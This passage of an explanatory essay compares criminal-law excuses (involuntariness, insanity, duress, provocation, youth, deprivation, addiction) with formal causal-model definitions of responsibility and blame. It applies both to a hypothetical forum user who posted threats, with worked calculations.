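Neither version solves the problem of mistaken forecasts. A wrongly convicted man may later prove that someone else committed the crime, but a man detained on a forecast can hardly prove that he would have done no harm, because detention takes away his chance to show it.

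### Where Daniel's treatment would differ

The morning after the threats, people who accept desert and people who reject it could do much the same things. They could delete the posts, tell Daniel he acted wrongly, ask him to explain himself and keep him away from the manager. They could even send him the same rebuke, provided it didn't say he deserved to suffer.

They would be more likely to disagree if Daniel apologized, got help and clearly posed no further danger. Pereboom would see little left to do except repair the damage to the manager, though he allows penalties to deter others in some restricted cases. A retributivist could insist that Daniel still deserved punishment. Dennett could agree that he deserved whatever penalty the rules set, as long as the rules themselves did enough good.

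If the abuse in Daniel's childhood damaged his self-control, a court that sentences by desert has a reason to be lenient, but a court that sentences by how dangerous he is may have a reason to restrict him for longer, because he is more likely to offend again. Under Caruso's model, though, the state would also have to try to repair the damage, which a shorter sentence alone would not do.

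## Excuses in criminal law

Criminal courts convict and sentence people without settling whether anyone has free will. They decide blame using tests that judges and legislatures have developed over centuries, nearly all of which concern what the person could understand or control. An AI system helping a court try Daniel would have to relate its information about him to these tests.

The Model Penal Code is a model statute that the American Law Institute, an organization of lawyers and judges, completed in 1962. Many US states have adopted parts of it. Under the provisions reprinted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, a crime normally requires a voluntary act and a culpable state of mind, which means that the person acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Culpability is how much blame an offender bears for an offense. Acting recklessly means consciously disregarding a serious risk.

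In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people can be convicted of making threats only if they were at least reckless about how others would take their words. So if Daniel's posts really had been lines from a film, and it had never occurred to him that anyone might find them threatening, he would not have committed a crime that needed an excuse.

### Voluntary acts

Section 2.01 of the Code requires a voluntary act, or a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. Reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep and conduct under hypnosis don't count as voluntary. This rule protects a driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure, but not one who knows the danger. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of a man who killed four children during a seizure, because he knew he was prone to seizures and had chosen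 to drive.

Early one morning in May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, drove 23 kilometers to the home of his wife's parents, killed her mother with a kitchen knife and seriously injured her father. He then drove to a police station and said he had just killed two people. He had been on excellent terms with both of his in-laws. Five experts testified that he had been sleepwalking throughout, and the prosecution didn't contradict them. The jury acquitted him. In *R. v. Parks* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal, on the principle that criminal law should punish only people who act voluntarily.

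Parks had had a very stressful year. He had lost money betting on horses, stolen about $30,000 from his employer and lost his job. Stress may help to explain both the theft and the sleepwalking, but he still faced court proceedings for the theft. He escaped blame for the killing because he was asleep.

The judges also had to decide whether sleepwalking was a "disease of the mind", which would have meant an insanity verdict instead of a full acquittal. They considered that he was unlikely to do it again. vLex's *R. v. Luedecke (J.)* reports that, in a later case about violence during sleep, the Ontario Court of Appeal noted a strong preference for the mental disorder verdict, which lets the authorities keep control of the person. The choice between these verdicts therefore depends partly on the danger the defendant may pose in the future, though neither verdict blames the defendant.

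Getting drunk is usually not an excuse. Under section 2.08, a drunk person who misses a risk that he would have noticed when sober still counts as reckless. The hardest cases involve people so intoxicated that they lose control of their bodies. In *R. v. Sullivan* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed the acquittal of a man who had become violent in such a state after taking drugs voluntarily. Parliament responded within weeks by making people liable if they had been criminally negligent in getting into that state.

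### Insanity

In January 1843 Daniel M'Naghten shot and killed Edward Drummond, the British prime minister's secretary. Medical witnesses testified that delusions had taken away his control, and the jury acquitted him. After a public outcry, the House of Lords asked the country's senior judges to state the law. Their answers, printed in *M'Naghten's Case*, became the standard test of insanity. The defense must show that a "disease of the mind" had so damaged the defendant's reason that he did not know "the nature and quality of the act", or did not know that it was wrong.

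The judges added that courts should treat a man with a limited delusion as if the delusion were true. If he kills someone he wrongly believes is about to kill him, he is not guilty, because self-defense would have justified the killing. But he is guilty if he kills in revenge for an imaginary attack on his reputation, because a real attack would not have justified it either.

The M'Naghten test doesn't excuse people who know that they are doing wrong but can't stop. Section 4.01 of the Model Penal Code does so by excusing anyone who, because of mental disease or defect, "lacks substantial capacity" to appreciate that his conduct is criminal or wrongful, or "to conform his conduct to the requirements of law". According to the Code's official notes, published by Legal Tools, the loss of capacity need not be total. The section also excludes any abnormality that shows itself only in repeated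 crime, so a defense lawyer can't argue that a defendant must be ill because he keeps offending.

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Physical or mental disease, disorder, or defect excluding penal responsibility* follows the Code closely. New York's statute, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Insanity*, includes only the part about knowing or appreciating. Congress and several states dropped the self-control part after a jury acquitted John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan in 1981.

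One American test made causation the central question. In *Durham v. United States* (1954), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that a defendant was not responsible if his act was the product of a mental disease or defect. Psychiatrists ended up deciding cases by testifying about whether an act was a "product", and the court abandoned the test in 1972.

*Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, shows how far a state may narrow the insanity defense. James Kahler shot his estranged wife, their two daughters and his wife's grandmother. Kansas acquits mentally ill defendants only if their illness kept them from forming the intent that the crime requires, and four other states had similar rules. Kahler argued that the Constitution also requires states to acquit people whose illness kept them from telling right from wrong. The justices rejected his argument by six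 votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that no single test of insanity was so deeply rooted in American tradition that every state had to use it. She added that Kansas defendants can raise any aspect of their illness at sentencing, and that judges can send them to a psychiatric facility instead of a prison.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, compared a man who kills someone because he thinks the victim is a dog with a man who kills someone because he thinks a dog ordered him to. Kansas would acquit only the first, since the second intends to kill a person. If blame depends on being able to recognize reasons, Breyer is right that this is a strange distinction. But the Court was deciding what the Constitution requires, and a rule can be constitutional while being much less fair than another.

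The burden of proof matters too, especially for a system that reports probabilities. Under the Code, once there is some evidence of insanity, the prosecution must disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas the M'Naghten rules require the defense to prove it. If a model estimated a 30% chance that Daniel had lost the relevant capacity, that would be enough to acquit him under the Code, but not if he had to prove his insanity.

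An acquittal on this ground might not help the defendant much. Under the Code, the court must then commit him to an institution, and at a release hearing he must prove that he isn't dangerous. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed a hospital to keep confining a man who had tried to steal a jacket, although it had already held him longer than the one-year maximum sentence for that crime.

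### Duress

Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code excuses a person who commits a crime because someone used or threatened unlawful force against him or another person, if "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation" could not have resisted. The defense is not available to people who recklessly put themselves in a position where such threats were likely. In *United States v. Contento-Pachon* (1984), a taxi driver from Bogotá swallowed 129 balloons of cocaine and flew to Los Angeles. He said that a drug dealer had threatened to kill his wife and small child if he refused. The trial judge would not let him present a duress defense, but an appeals court ruled that a jury should hear it.

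Legal Tools' notes call the standard "partially objective", because it isn't enough that the threat overwhelmed this particular defendant. Someone using a causal model to apply the test would have to keep the threat the same and replace the defendant with a person of ordinary firmness. The probability that the defendant himself would give in is the wrong number to use, since it might be high only because he is unusually timid. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #67* proposes a slightly more personal standard, based on what a reasonable person "of the same background" would have done.

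Duress wouldn't help Daniel. The users who piled on may have goaded him, but nobody threatened to hurt him unless he wrote the posts.

### Provocation and emotional disturbance

Under the traditional rule, provocation reduces murder to manslaughter if the killer lost control in a way that a reasonable person might have. Courts accepted only a few kinds of provocation, such as a violent assault or the discovery of a spouse's adultery, and insults were rarely enough. Section 210.3 of the Model Penal Code is broader. It reduces murder to manslaughter if the killer acted under "extreme mental or emotional disturbance for which there is reasonable explanation or excuse", and the explanation must be reasonable from the viewpoint of someone in the killer's situation.

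New York adopted a similar rule, and the leading case on it is the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Casassa* (1980). Victor Casassa had casually dated a neighbor, Victoria Lo Consolo, and said he was devastated when she told him that she was not falling in love with him. Some months later he brought her a gift of wine and liquor, and when she refused it, he stabbed her to death. According to LexPlug's *People v. Casassa*, the defense requires both a real disturbance and a reasonable explanation for it. The trial judge accepted that Casassa had been disturbed but found his reaction too peculiar to him to be reasonable, and the Court of Appeals upheld his murder conviction.

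In *People v Sepe*, a New York Appellate Division case, the defendant had beaten his girlfriend to death with a baseball bat in 2008. He had a long history of psychiatric illness. His business was failing, anxiety kept him awake, and he dreaded hosting a large family dinner at Easter. The jury convicted him of murder. New York Appellate Digest's *Jury Should Have Accepted Extreme Emotional Disturbance Affirmative Defense* (2013) reports that the appeal judges, over a dissent, found the verdict against the weight of the evidence.

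A good causal model might explain both killings equally well. But "reasonable explanation" is also a moral standard, because judges must decide how much sympathy the killer's reaction deserves. Their sympathy can be misplaced. The legal scholar Victoria Nourse reviewed such cases in the 1990s and found that the broader rule had helped men who killed women for leaving them.

Daniel's insomnia resembles Sepe's in some ways, but this defense applies only to killings, so Daniel could raise the pile-on and the lost sleep only at sentencing.

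### Youth

The traditional common law exempted children under seven from criminal liability and presumed that those under 14 lacked the capacity for crime. For older teenagers, youth is mainly a reason for a lighter sentence. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Supreme Court banned the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. Christopher Simmons was 17 when he broke into a woman's house, tied her up and threw her off a bridge. He knew what he was doing, and had told friends that they would get away with it because they were minors. The Court still held that teenagers as a group are less culpable than adults, because they are more impulsive, more easily influenced by others and less settled in character.

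*Graham v. Florida* (2010) prohibited life sentences without parole for minors convicted of crimes other than homicide. *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) prohibited laws that made such sentences automatic for minors convicted of homicide.

The Court admitted in *Roper* that some 17-year-olds are as mature as adults. It drew a fixed line anyway, partly because it feared that the brutality of a crime would lead jurors to ignore the offender's youth. A model that could measure maturity would weaken the case for a fixed line, but it wouldn't stop jurors from reacting to the crime. Daniel, at 24, is too old for these rules, and even for the one that the highest court in Massachusetts adopted in 2024, which prohibits life without parole for people under 21.

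### A civil-law comparison

Italy's criminal code makes similar distinctions. An act must first belong to the person psychologically, a requirement called *suitas*. In *Looking for the right intention*, Rigoni, Sammicheli and Sartori (2015) distinguish *suitas* from having a guilty mind and from being mentally healthy. A man with schizophrenia who shoots his neighbor by accident has no guilty mind. If he shoots the neighbor on purpose during a psychotic episode, the act is his and he intends it, but a court would still find him not guilty because of his illness.

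Italian law treats partial incapacity and emotion differently from the American codes. If a mental illness greatly reduces, but does not remove, a person's capacity to understand or control his actions, he is entitled to a lower sentence for any crime, not only murder. But under article 90, emotions and passions neither remove nor reduce this capacity. A judge may still reduce the sentence of someone who acted in anger at another person's unjust act. This might help Daniel if the pile-on counted as unjust and caused his anger.

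In 2009 an appeal court in Trieste cut a killer's sentence by a year, partly because he had gene variants associated with aggression. Stephen Morse would probably say the judges confused a cause of violence with an excuse for it.

### The psycholegal error

In *Causation, Compulsion, and Involuntariness*, Morse argues that some lawyers and psychiatrists mistakenly assume that if an act has a cause, the person was compelled to do it. Morse recognizes only two ordinary kinds of compulsion, and very few acts fit either. In one, a physical force moves someone's body, as when a doctor taps a knee. In the other, someone faces a terrible choice with no reasonable alternative, as in duress.

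Others think that causation excuses people even without compulsion. Morse replies with the example of a writer who turns on her lamp because it is getting dark. Her act has an obvious cause, but she is plainly responsible for it. Someone might try to keep the excuse from covering everyone by claiming that only some acts have causes, but Morse calls that claim wildly implausible.

Morse thinks responsibility depends on whether the person was capable of being rational. In his view, a man with a brain tumor that affects his behavior is responsible if he still acts rationally and with the required intent, while a man who can't think rationally is not responsible, even if doctors find nothing wrong with his brain. Likewise, courts excuse children because they are less rational than adults, not because their behavior is "more caused". In a talk reported in The Dartmouth's *Rationality required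 for responsibility prof says* (2009), Morse said that if an offender was reasonably rational, "I don't care what your brain looks like or what your childhood was like".

In *Causation and the Excuses* (1985), the legal philosopher Michael Moore similarly rejects the causal theory of excuse, which holds that courts excuse people because causes beyond their control produced their acts. If that were the reason, any offender could seek an excuse by pointing to such causes, from a provocation to an abusive childhood. *Resurrecting the Causal Theory of the Excuses* tries to revive the theory but concedes that few criminal law scholars support it.

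Morse and Moore are clearly right about existing law. Criminal courts have never accepted causation as a general excuse, and even the *Durham* test required a mental disease. But this doesn't show that the law is just, as hard incompatibilists would point out. Moore thinks that Morse's argument is incomplete without a full defense of compatibilism. Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen claim that neuroscience will undermine retributive punishment, but Pardo (2011) disputes this in *Neuroscience, Normativity, and Retributivism*.

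Morse's test also leaves little room to excuse people who think clearly but can't control themselves. He suspects that most of them actually have a problem with rationality. That may be true of someone whose craving keeps them from considering anything else, but his view requires a very broad definition of "rationality".

### Severe deprivation

David Bazelon, the judge who wrote the *Durham* opinion, came to think that mental illness was too narrow a ground for excusing people. In *United States v. Alexander* (1973), he dissented in the case of Benjamin Murdock, a young Black man who had grown up poor in the Watts district of Los Angeles. Murdock took part in a shooting that killed two white Marines at a Washington restaurant. One of the Marines had allegedly used a racial insult. A psychiatrist testified that Murdock's upbringing had shaped his reaction. The trial judge told the jury to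 disregard whether Murdock had a "rotten social background". Bazelon thought the jury should have been free to consider it.

In *The Morality of the Criminal Law* (1976), David Bazelon wanted jurors to ask whether the defendant's mind, emotions or self-control were so impaired, whatever the cause, that it would be unjust to hold him responsible. He also argued that a society has little right to condemn people for crimes that result from terrible conditions it has done nothing to change.

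In a 1985 article, the legal scholar Richard Delgado proposed a defense based on extreme deprivation and suggested several forms it could take. Such deprivation might leave someone subject to uncontrollable rage, or unable to control his conduct more generally. It might also isolate him so completely from mainstream society that he never absorbed its rules.

Morse answered Bazelon. In a passage that Logan and Prescott quote, he granted that poverty can make it harder to obey the law, but said that the poor still have a choice and that most of them choose to obey. He also thought that broader excuses would endanger the public and insult the people they were meant to help, by treating them as unable to run their own lives. The worry about public safety goes back to at least 1846, when Pennsylvania's chief justice, John Gibson, acknowledged that an "unseen ligament" might press on a man's mind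 and draw him into crime, but feared that social order would collapse if juries generally accepted this as a defense.

Most poor people obey the law, so poverty alone doesn't take away the ability to choose. But their obedience is much weaker evidence about the few who suffered the worst treatment, and fear of too many acquittals is no evidence that a particular defendant could have controlled himself. Bazelon and Delgado can also avoid the psycholegal error, which is to treat a cause of behavior as an excuse in itself. Their argument is sound if deprivation destroyed someone's capacity for self-control, because the excuse would then be the lost capacity. It would be arbitrary to excuse a man who lost that capacity through disease but convict one who lost it through years of beatings.

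Bazelon's separate point about society's guilt concerns the state's standing to blame. It resembles the complaint that a forum that promoted the pile-on has no standing to rebuke Daniel. A neglectful state may have weak standing, but Murdock's victims had not neglected him, and the people who suffer most from crime in poor neighborhoods are usually poor themselves.

No US state has adopted Delgado's defense, but deprivation does matter at sentencing. In *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982), the Supreme Court overturned a 16-year-old's death sentence because the judge had refused to consider his violent upbringing. Australia's High Court held in *Bugmy v The Queen* (2013) that the effects of profound childhood deprivation don't fade with time, so judges must still consider them when an adult has offended repeatedly. The court added that the same history may also suggest that he is dangerous. Morse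 has since moved some way in this direction by proposing a verdict of "guilty but partially responsible" for people whose rationality was seriously reduced, whatever the cause.

### Addiction

Addiction is hard to classify because addicts plan, bargain and hide what they are doing, yet many sincerely try to stop and fail. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to be addicted to narcotics, even for someone who had never used or possessed drugs in the state. The Court compared addiction to an illness and said even one day in prison would be too much for the "crime" of having a common cold.

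Leroy Powell, an alcoholic whom Texas had fined for being drunk in public, tried to extend this rule from the condition to the behavior it produces. He lost five to four in *Powell v. Texas* (1968). The main opinion held that states should stay free to set their own standards of responsibility, because ideas about medicine, morality and human nature keep changing. Justice Byron White, whose vote decided the case, thought it might be wrong to punish an addict for giving in to an irresistible urge, but he found that Powell had not shown he was unable to stay off the streets while drunk.

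Powell's testimony shows how difficult the question is. He had taken only one drink on the morning of his trial, and he told the prosecutor that he had stopped because he was due in court. That suggests he could respond to a good reason. His lawyer then got him to agree that he had stopped because he had no money for another. Both explanations fit what he did, and to choose between them, one would need to know whether he would still have stopped that morning if he had had the money.

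Morse thinks most addicts are responsible for seeking and using drugs, and for crimes connected with their addiction. American courts generally agree about the crimes. In *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), the Supreme Court declined to extend *Robinson* and allowed cities to punish homeless people for camping in public.

### Findings about Daniel

A causal model might return any of the findings below. "Full excuse" here means anything that would lead to an acquittal, and "legally irrelevant" means that the finding does not by itself reduce his blame.

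| Finding about Daniel | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| He typed the posts while sleepwalking. | Full excuse | He performed no voluntary act. |
| He was sober, and it never occurred to him that anyone could take the posts as threats. | Full excuse | He was not even reckless, so he committed no crime. |
| A severe mental illness left him unable to know that the threats were wrong. | Full excuse in most states; mitigation in Kansas | Kansas acquits only if the illness prevented the required state of mind. |
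| He knew the threats were wrong, but a mental illness left him with almost no ability to stop himself. | Full excuse in Hawaii; mitigation in New York | Only some states include self-control in their insanity test. |
| Someone had threatened to attack his sister unless he wrote the posts. | Full excuse | This is duress, if a person of reasonable firmness would also have given in. |
| The pile-on enraged him. | Mitigation | Emotional disturbance can reduce murder to manslaughter, but it is no defense to making threats. |
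| A week of poor sleep weakened his self-control. | Mitigation | Tiredness is not a mental disease, and he could still have stopped. |
| Childhood abuse left him unusually impulsive. | Mitigation | No state has a deprivation defense, but a judge can consider his history at sentencing. |
| He failed to see that the posts were frightening only because he had chosen to get drunk. | Legally irrelevant | The Model Penal Code treats him as reckless anyway. |
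| He has a gene variant linked to aggression, but normal reasoning and self-control. | Legally irrelevant | A cause that leaves his capacities intact does not excuse him. |
| The system had given him a 90% chance of posting threats. | Legally irrelevant | A forecast does not show that he was unable to stop. |

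## Computing blame from a causal model

The legal tests have a few broad categories for findings about Daniel, and a judge decides how much a week of lost sleep should count. A program needs more exact rules. Since 2004, researchers have proposed definitions of responsibility and blame that let a program calculate each one from a causal model, usually as a number between 0 and 1.

### Structural causal models

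Most of these definitions use structural causal models, which *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes as the de facto standard in machine learning. Some variables in such a model are background conditions, whose values come from outside the model. Every other variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, deletes the equation that would otherwise determine it, and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, closing the forum at night would change when sleepless users post but not how sleepless they are, so they would be just as likely to post threats. To find out what difference Daniel's posts made, a program intervenes on his action, setting it first to posting and then to not posting, and compares the results.

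### Degrees of responsibility

A simple test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the act. The test fails when more people act than the outcome requires. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so by this test nobody's vote caused the victory.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern use a broader definition of a cause, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. Roughly, a vote is a cause if some change to the other votes would have made the result depend on it. If five of the eleven voters had switched sides, the score would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive.

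Chockler and Halpern turn this into a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the person. In the 11–0 election, k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, k is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1. Anyone who didn't cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

In a hypothetical pile-on against the manager, five users, including Daniel, each post something abusive, and the manager leaves the forum. Three abusive posts would have been enough to drive the manager away. Daniel's post would have been decisive if two of the other four users had stayed silent, so k is 2 and his degree of responsibility is 1/3. The other four have the same degree. The degrees add up to more than 1 because each measures how close a person came to being decisive, rather than that person's share of a total.

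If fifty users had posted, Daniel's degree of responsibility would have been 1/48, although his post would have been just as abusive. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also point out that, under a standard principle of American injury law, one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury.

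The result also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose the manager left after reading three posts and never saw Daniel's, which came fifth. A model that records only who posted still gives Daniel 1/3, but one that also records what the manager read gives him 0.

### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility depends on what actually happened, including things Daniel didn't know. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a person's degree of blame as the average of their degrees of responsibility across the possible situations, weighted by how likely the person thought each situation was before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has a live bullet and the rest have blanks, but nobody knows who has the live bullet. The man who has it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

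Suppose that before Daniel joined the pile-on, he thought there was a 50% chance that four others would post, a 25% chance that exactly two would, and a 25% chance that nobody else would. His degree of responsibility would be 1/3 in the first case, 1 in the second, and 0 in the third, where his post alone would not have driven the manager away. The weighted average is 5/12, or about 0.42. This is higher than his actual responsibility of 1/3 because he thought his post might be decisive, and it wasn't.

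Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave a person's intentions and alternatives out of their definition of blame, though they think moral judgments also require them. By their definition, President Truman was partly to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima, but deciding whether he acted wrongly requires comparing what he did with his alternatives.

### Blameworthiness and the cost of refraining

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring in the alternatives. Their score depends on how much the person expected the act to raise the probability of harm, compared with doing something else. It also depends on how much more the alternative would have cost them, in effort, time, emotional strain or danger. For each alternative, the formula is:

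**blameworthiness = rise in the probability of harm × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N**

If the act would not have raised the probability, the rise counts as 0. If the alternative would have had a lower cost, the extra cost also counts as 0. A person with several alternatives gets the highest of the resulting scores. N, which is larger than the cost of any available action, controls how much cost matters.

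Suppose the harm from Daniel's original threats is that the manager becomes afraid to leave his house, and that Daniel's only alternative was not to post. The table sets N at 10.

| Version | Expected chance of harm if he refrains | Expected chance if he posts | Cost of refraining | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel knows how frightening the posts are. | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.7 × 8/10 = 0.56 |
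| Someone will attack his sister unless he posts. | 0.1 | 0.8 | 9 | 0.7 × 1/10 = 0.07 |
| Daniel expects the manager to shrug the posts off. | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 × 8/10 = 0.16 |

Duress and ignorance lower the scores, and both can also be legal defenses. But someone has to choose N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect it to vary with the situation. If N were 100, the man protecting his sister would score 0.64, more than the 0.56 that the unthreatened Daniel gets when N is 10. The scores are therefore useful for comparing cases with the same N, but mean little on their own.

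Someone must also decide whose beliefs to use. A drunk driver may honestly think he is safe to drive, and a lazy doctor may not know about a drug's side effects because he never read the warnings. In such cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the beliefs the person should have had. If Daniel should have realized his threats would terrify the manager, his score in the third version goes back up to 0.56.

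Counting emotional costs can also let malice reduce blame. If Daniel hated his manager so much that holding back would have been agony, a modeler might put the cost at 6 instead of 2, which would cut his blame score from 0.56 to 0.28. Compatibilists can disregard difficulty that comes from malice, but the formula treats all costs alike, so the modeler would have to exclude any cost due to malice before calculating the score.

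The formula has no term for justification either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that someone who diverts a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, is fully blameworthy for that one death. By the same reasoning, the nurse who smashed a pharmacy window to save a customer could score close to 1 for the broken glass. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that other people might call this responsibility instead of blameworthiness. They define intention separately. Roughly, Daniel intended to frighten the manager if he would not have posted had the posts made no difference to the manager's fear. If he would have posted anyway to impress other users, frightening the manager was a side effect. They leave open how to combine intention with the score.

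### When the harm would happen anyway

The formula gives a strange result when many people act together. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a hundred fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each expects ten others to overfish whatever he does, so he overfishes too, and the fish die. Since nobody thought his own choice would change the outcome, everyone's blameworthiness is close to 0. Daniel would also score 0 for driving the manager off the forum if he had been certain that four other users would post, though his degree of blame under Chockler and Halpern's definition would still be 1/3.

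Friedenberg and Halpern's solution starts with the group. They estimate how much the fishermen could have reduced the danger by coordinating, for example by agreeing on fines, and what this would have cost them. If the fishermen shared no language and could hardly coordinate, the group's blameworthiness is low. They then divide the total using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that gives each member their average contribution across all the orders in which the group could have formed. If five users in a pile-on had the same influence and costs, and the group scored 0.9, each would get 0.18.

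This may still be too lenient, because each person's score shrinks as the crowd grows. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, avoids this by also counting the chance that a person's act *causes* the harm. In his example, each member of a firing squad is certain that the others will shoot. None of them can change the prisoner's chance of dying, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's standard nobody is responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable, since each of them could at least have avoided being one of the killers.

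On Beckers's definition, a person is responsible for an outcome they caused if they believed that another action would have made it less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made them less likely to be its cause. Daniel would therefore be responsible for driving the manager away even if he was sure that the others would do it without him. Beckers calculates the degree of responsibility by adding the rise in the probability of the outcome to the rise in the probability of the person causing it, with the second rise multiplied by a chosen weight. With a weight of 0.5, Daniel would get 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, however many others posted.

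Beckers calls this responsibility and treats blame as a further step that would have to account for harm and the burden on the person. Newer work has mostly extended the measurement of causal responsibility. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) measures it by how much one agent's movements reduce the actions open to another. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) proposes a graded measure for probabilistic causal models.

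### The probability that is missing

The formulas above use the probability of harm *if* Daniel posts threats and the probability of harm *if* he doesn't. They don't use the system's 90% forecast that he would post them, so his score would be the same if the forecast had been 5% or 100%.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention the objection that nobody could have done otherwise in a deterministic world, and reply in a footnote that they ignore it and "implicitly assume that agents always have choices". Beckers lists control as one of three conditions for responsibility, alongside causation and belief, but assumes it is always met. People do seem to consider control when they judge each other. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the psychologist Bernard Weiner's model, in which people consider whether the cause was controllable before they hold anyone responsible.

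A libertarian about free will could use the formulas too, but only for undetermined choices. Anyone who applies them to every choice and treats the result as a measure of what people deserve has already accepted compatibilism.

Vallentyne (2010) includes the missing probability in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, which holds people responsible only for the difference their choice makes to the chances that existed just before it. If there really was a 90% chance that Daniel would post, the manager's overall chance of harm was 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73. By posting, Daniel raised it to 0.8, so he is responsible for a rise of only 0.07, a tenth of the 0.7 that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from. If his choice was determined, the chance of harm was already 0.8 and he is responsible for nothing. Vallentyne accepts that his account makes responsibility incompatible with determinism.

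The account also has an odd result for habitual offenders. A bully who was 99% likely to post a threat would be much less responsible for it than a gentle person who was 5% likely to post one. Vallentyne answers that people are also responsible for the effects of their past choices, and many small contributions can add up. This helps if the bully had many chances to become a better person, but not if he was cruel from the start. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner object that a person's disposition to act is hard to measure.

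A forecast can still enter their formula indirectly. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, built a system that learns a model from data and then computes the same blameworthiness score. When it has to learn what people value, it assumes that the probability of a decision is proportional to how much the person expects to gain from it. If people like Daniel post threats nine times as often as they hold back, the system would infer that posting is worth nine times as much to them. Holding back would then look like a large sacrifice, and their blameworthiness would fall. A designer who wants to keep predictability from becoming an excuse would have to estimate that sacrifice from something other than how often people post.

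### Adding the causes of the choice

Suppose a programmer extends the model to explain why Daniel posted. In the new equation, he posts if and only if he was abused as a child, has slept badly and is facing a pile-on. All three conditions hold, so in this model he was certain to post.

His blameworthiness remains 0.56. To calculate it, the program sets his action to "does not post", which deletes the new equation, and then works out the probability of harm as before. The score would stay the same however far back the programmer traced the causes of his action.

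The added causes matter only if they change one of the inputs. If the users who piled on had also frightened the manager, so that Daniel thought the chance of harm was already 0.5 without his posts, his score would drop to 0.3 × 8/10 = 0.24. If his lost sleep raised the cost of holding back from 2 to 5, it would drop to 0.7 × 5/10 = 0.35. This is close to the compatibilist view that a cause does not excuse people by itself, but can reduce their blame by changing what they knew or how hard it was to act well.

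Adding causes also doesn't reduce Daniel's responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's definition. Suppose the manager is frightened if and only if Daniel posts. Each of the three conditions was necessary for the post, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the manager's fear, as does the post itself. Whoever abused Daniel as a child would therefore be fully responsible, in this causal sense, for the fear of a man they had never met. Their degree of *blame* would be close to 0, since they could hardly have imagined it. The existence of the forum would also get a degree of responsibility of 1 if the model included it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that considers what is normal, which could give a program grounds for singling out the abuse.

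### What a hard incompatibilist would object

A hard incompatibilist would object to the list of available actions, which someone draws up before the calculation begins. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would list only one action for a person having an epileptic seizure, so there is nothing to compare it with and the score is 0. They say that someone with a gun to his head could have one option or two, depending on how we model the case. Daniel's list has two. But if determinism is true, only one action was possible for him given the past, and a hard incompatibilist would say that his list should have one entry, as in the seizure case. The same would apply to everyone else, so everyone would score 0.

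Pereboom's four Professor Plum cases sharpen the objection. In each, Plum expects his act to kill White, could apparently refrain, and would find refraining about equally hard. The formula therefore gives him the same score whether he had a normal upbringing or neuroscientists had just pressed a button to make him more selfish. Few compatibilists would be happy with this. Fischer, for example, thinks Plum is not responsible in the button case. Beckers's control condition doesn't help. He meant it for AI systems, and he counts anything a system does when its program runs correctly as under its control, so a man whom scientists had programmed from birth could also meet it.

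Vallentyne's formula would not satisfy a hard incompatibilist like Pereboom either, because it gives Daniel some responsibility if his choice was undetermined. Pereboom thinks chance gives people no more control than determinism does. Vallentyne replies that an undetermined choice isn't random if the person makes it deliberately and for reasons.

A compatibilist can defend the two entries on Daniel's list by arguing that he would have held back if he had seen a strong enough reason to, whereas no reason could have stopped the seizure. But none of these formulas includes a test of that capacity. A system would have to establish it first, for instance from evidence about how people in his position respond to a moderator's warning, before 0.56 would be a plausible measure of how much he is to blame. A hard incompatibilist could still use the number to decide whom to ask for an explanation, while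 denying that anyone with a high score deserves to suffer.

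## Experiments on whether causal explanations reduce blame

Adding the causes of Daniel's choice to a causal model doesn't change the blame score that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives him, but learning about those causes might change how much people blame him. In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, Greene and Cohen (2004) predict that as science explains human action in more detail, the public will stop believing that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Psychologists have since run many experiments relevant to this prediction. Explanations often change what people think about an offender's freedom, but much less often the punishment.

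### Greene and Cohen's forecast

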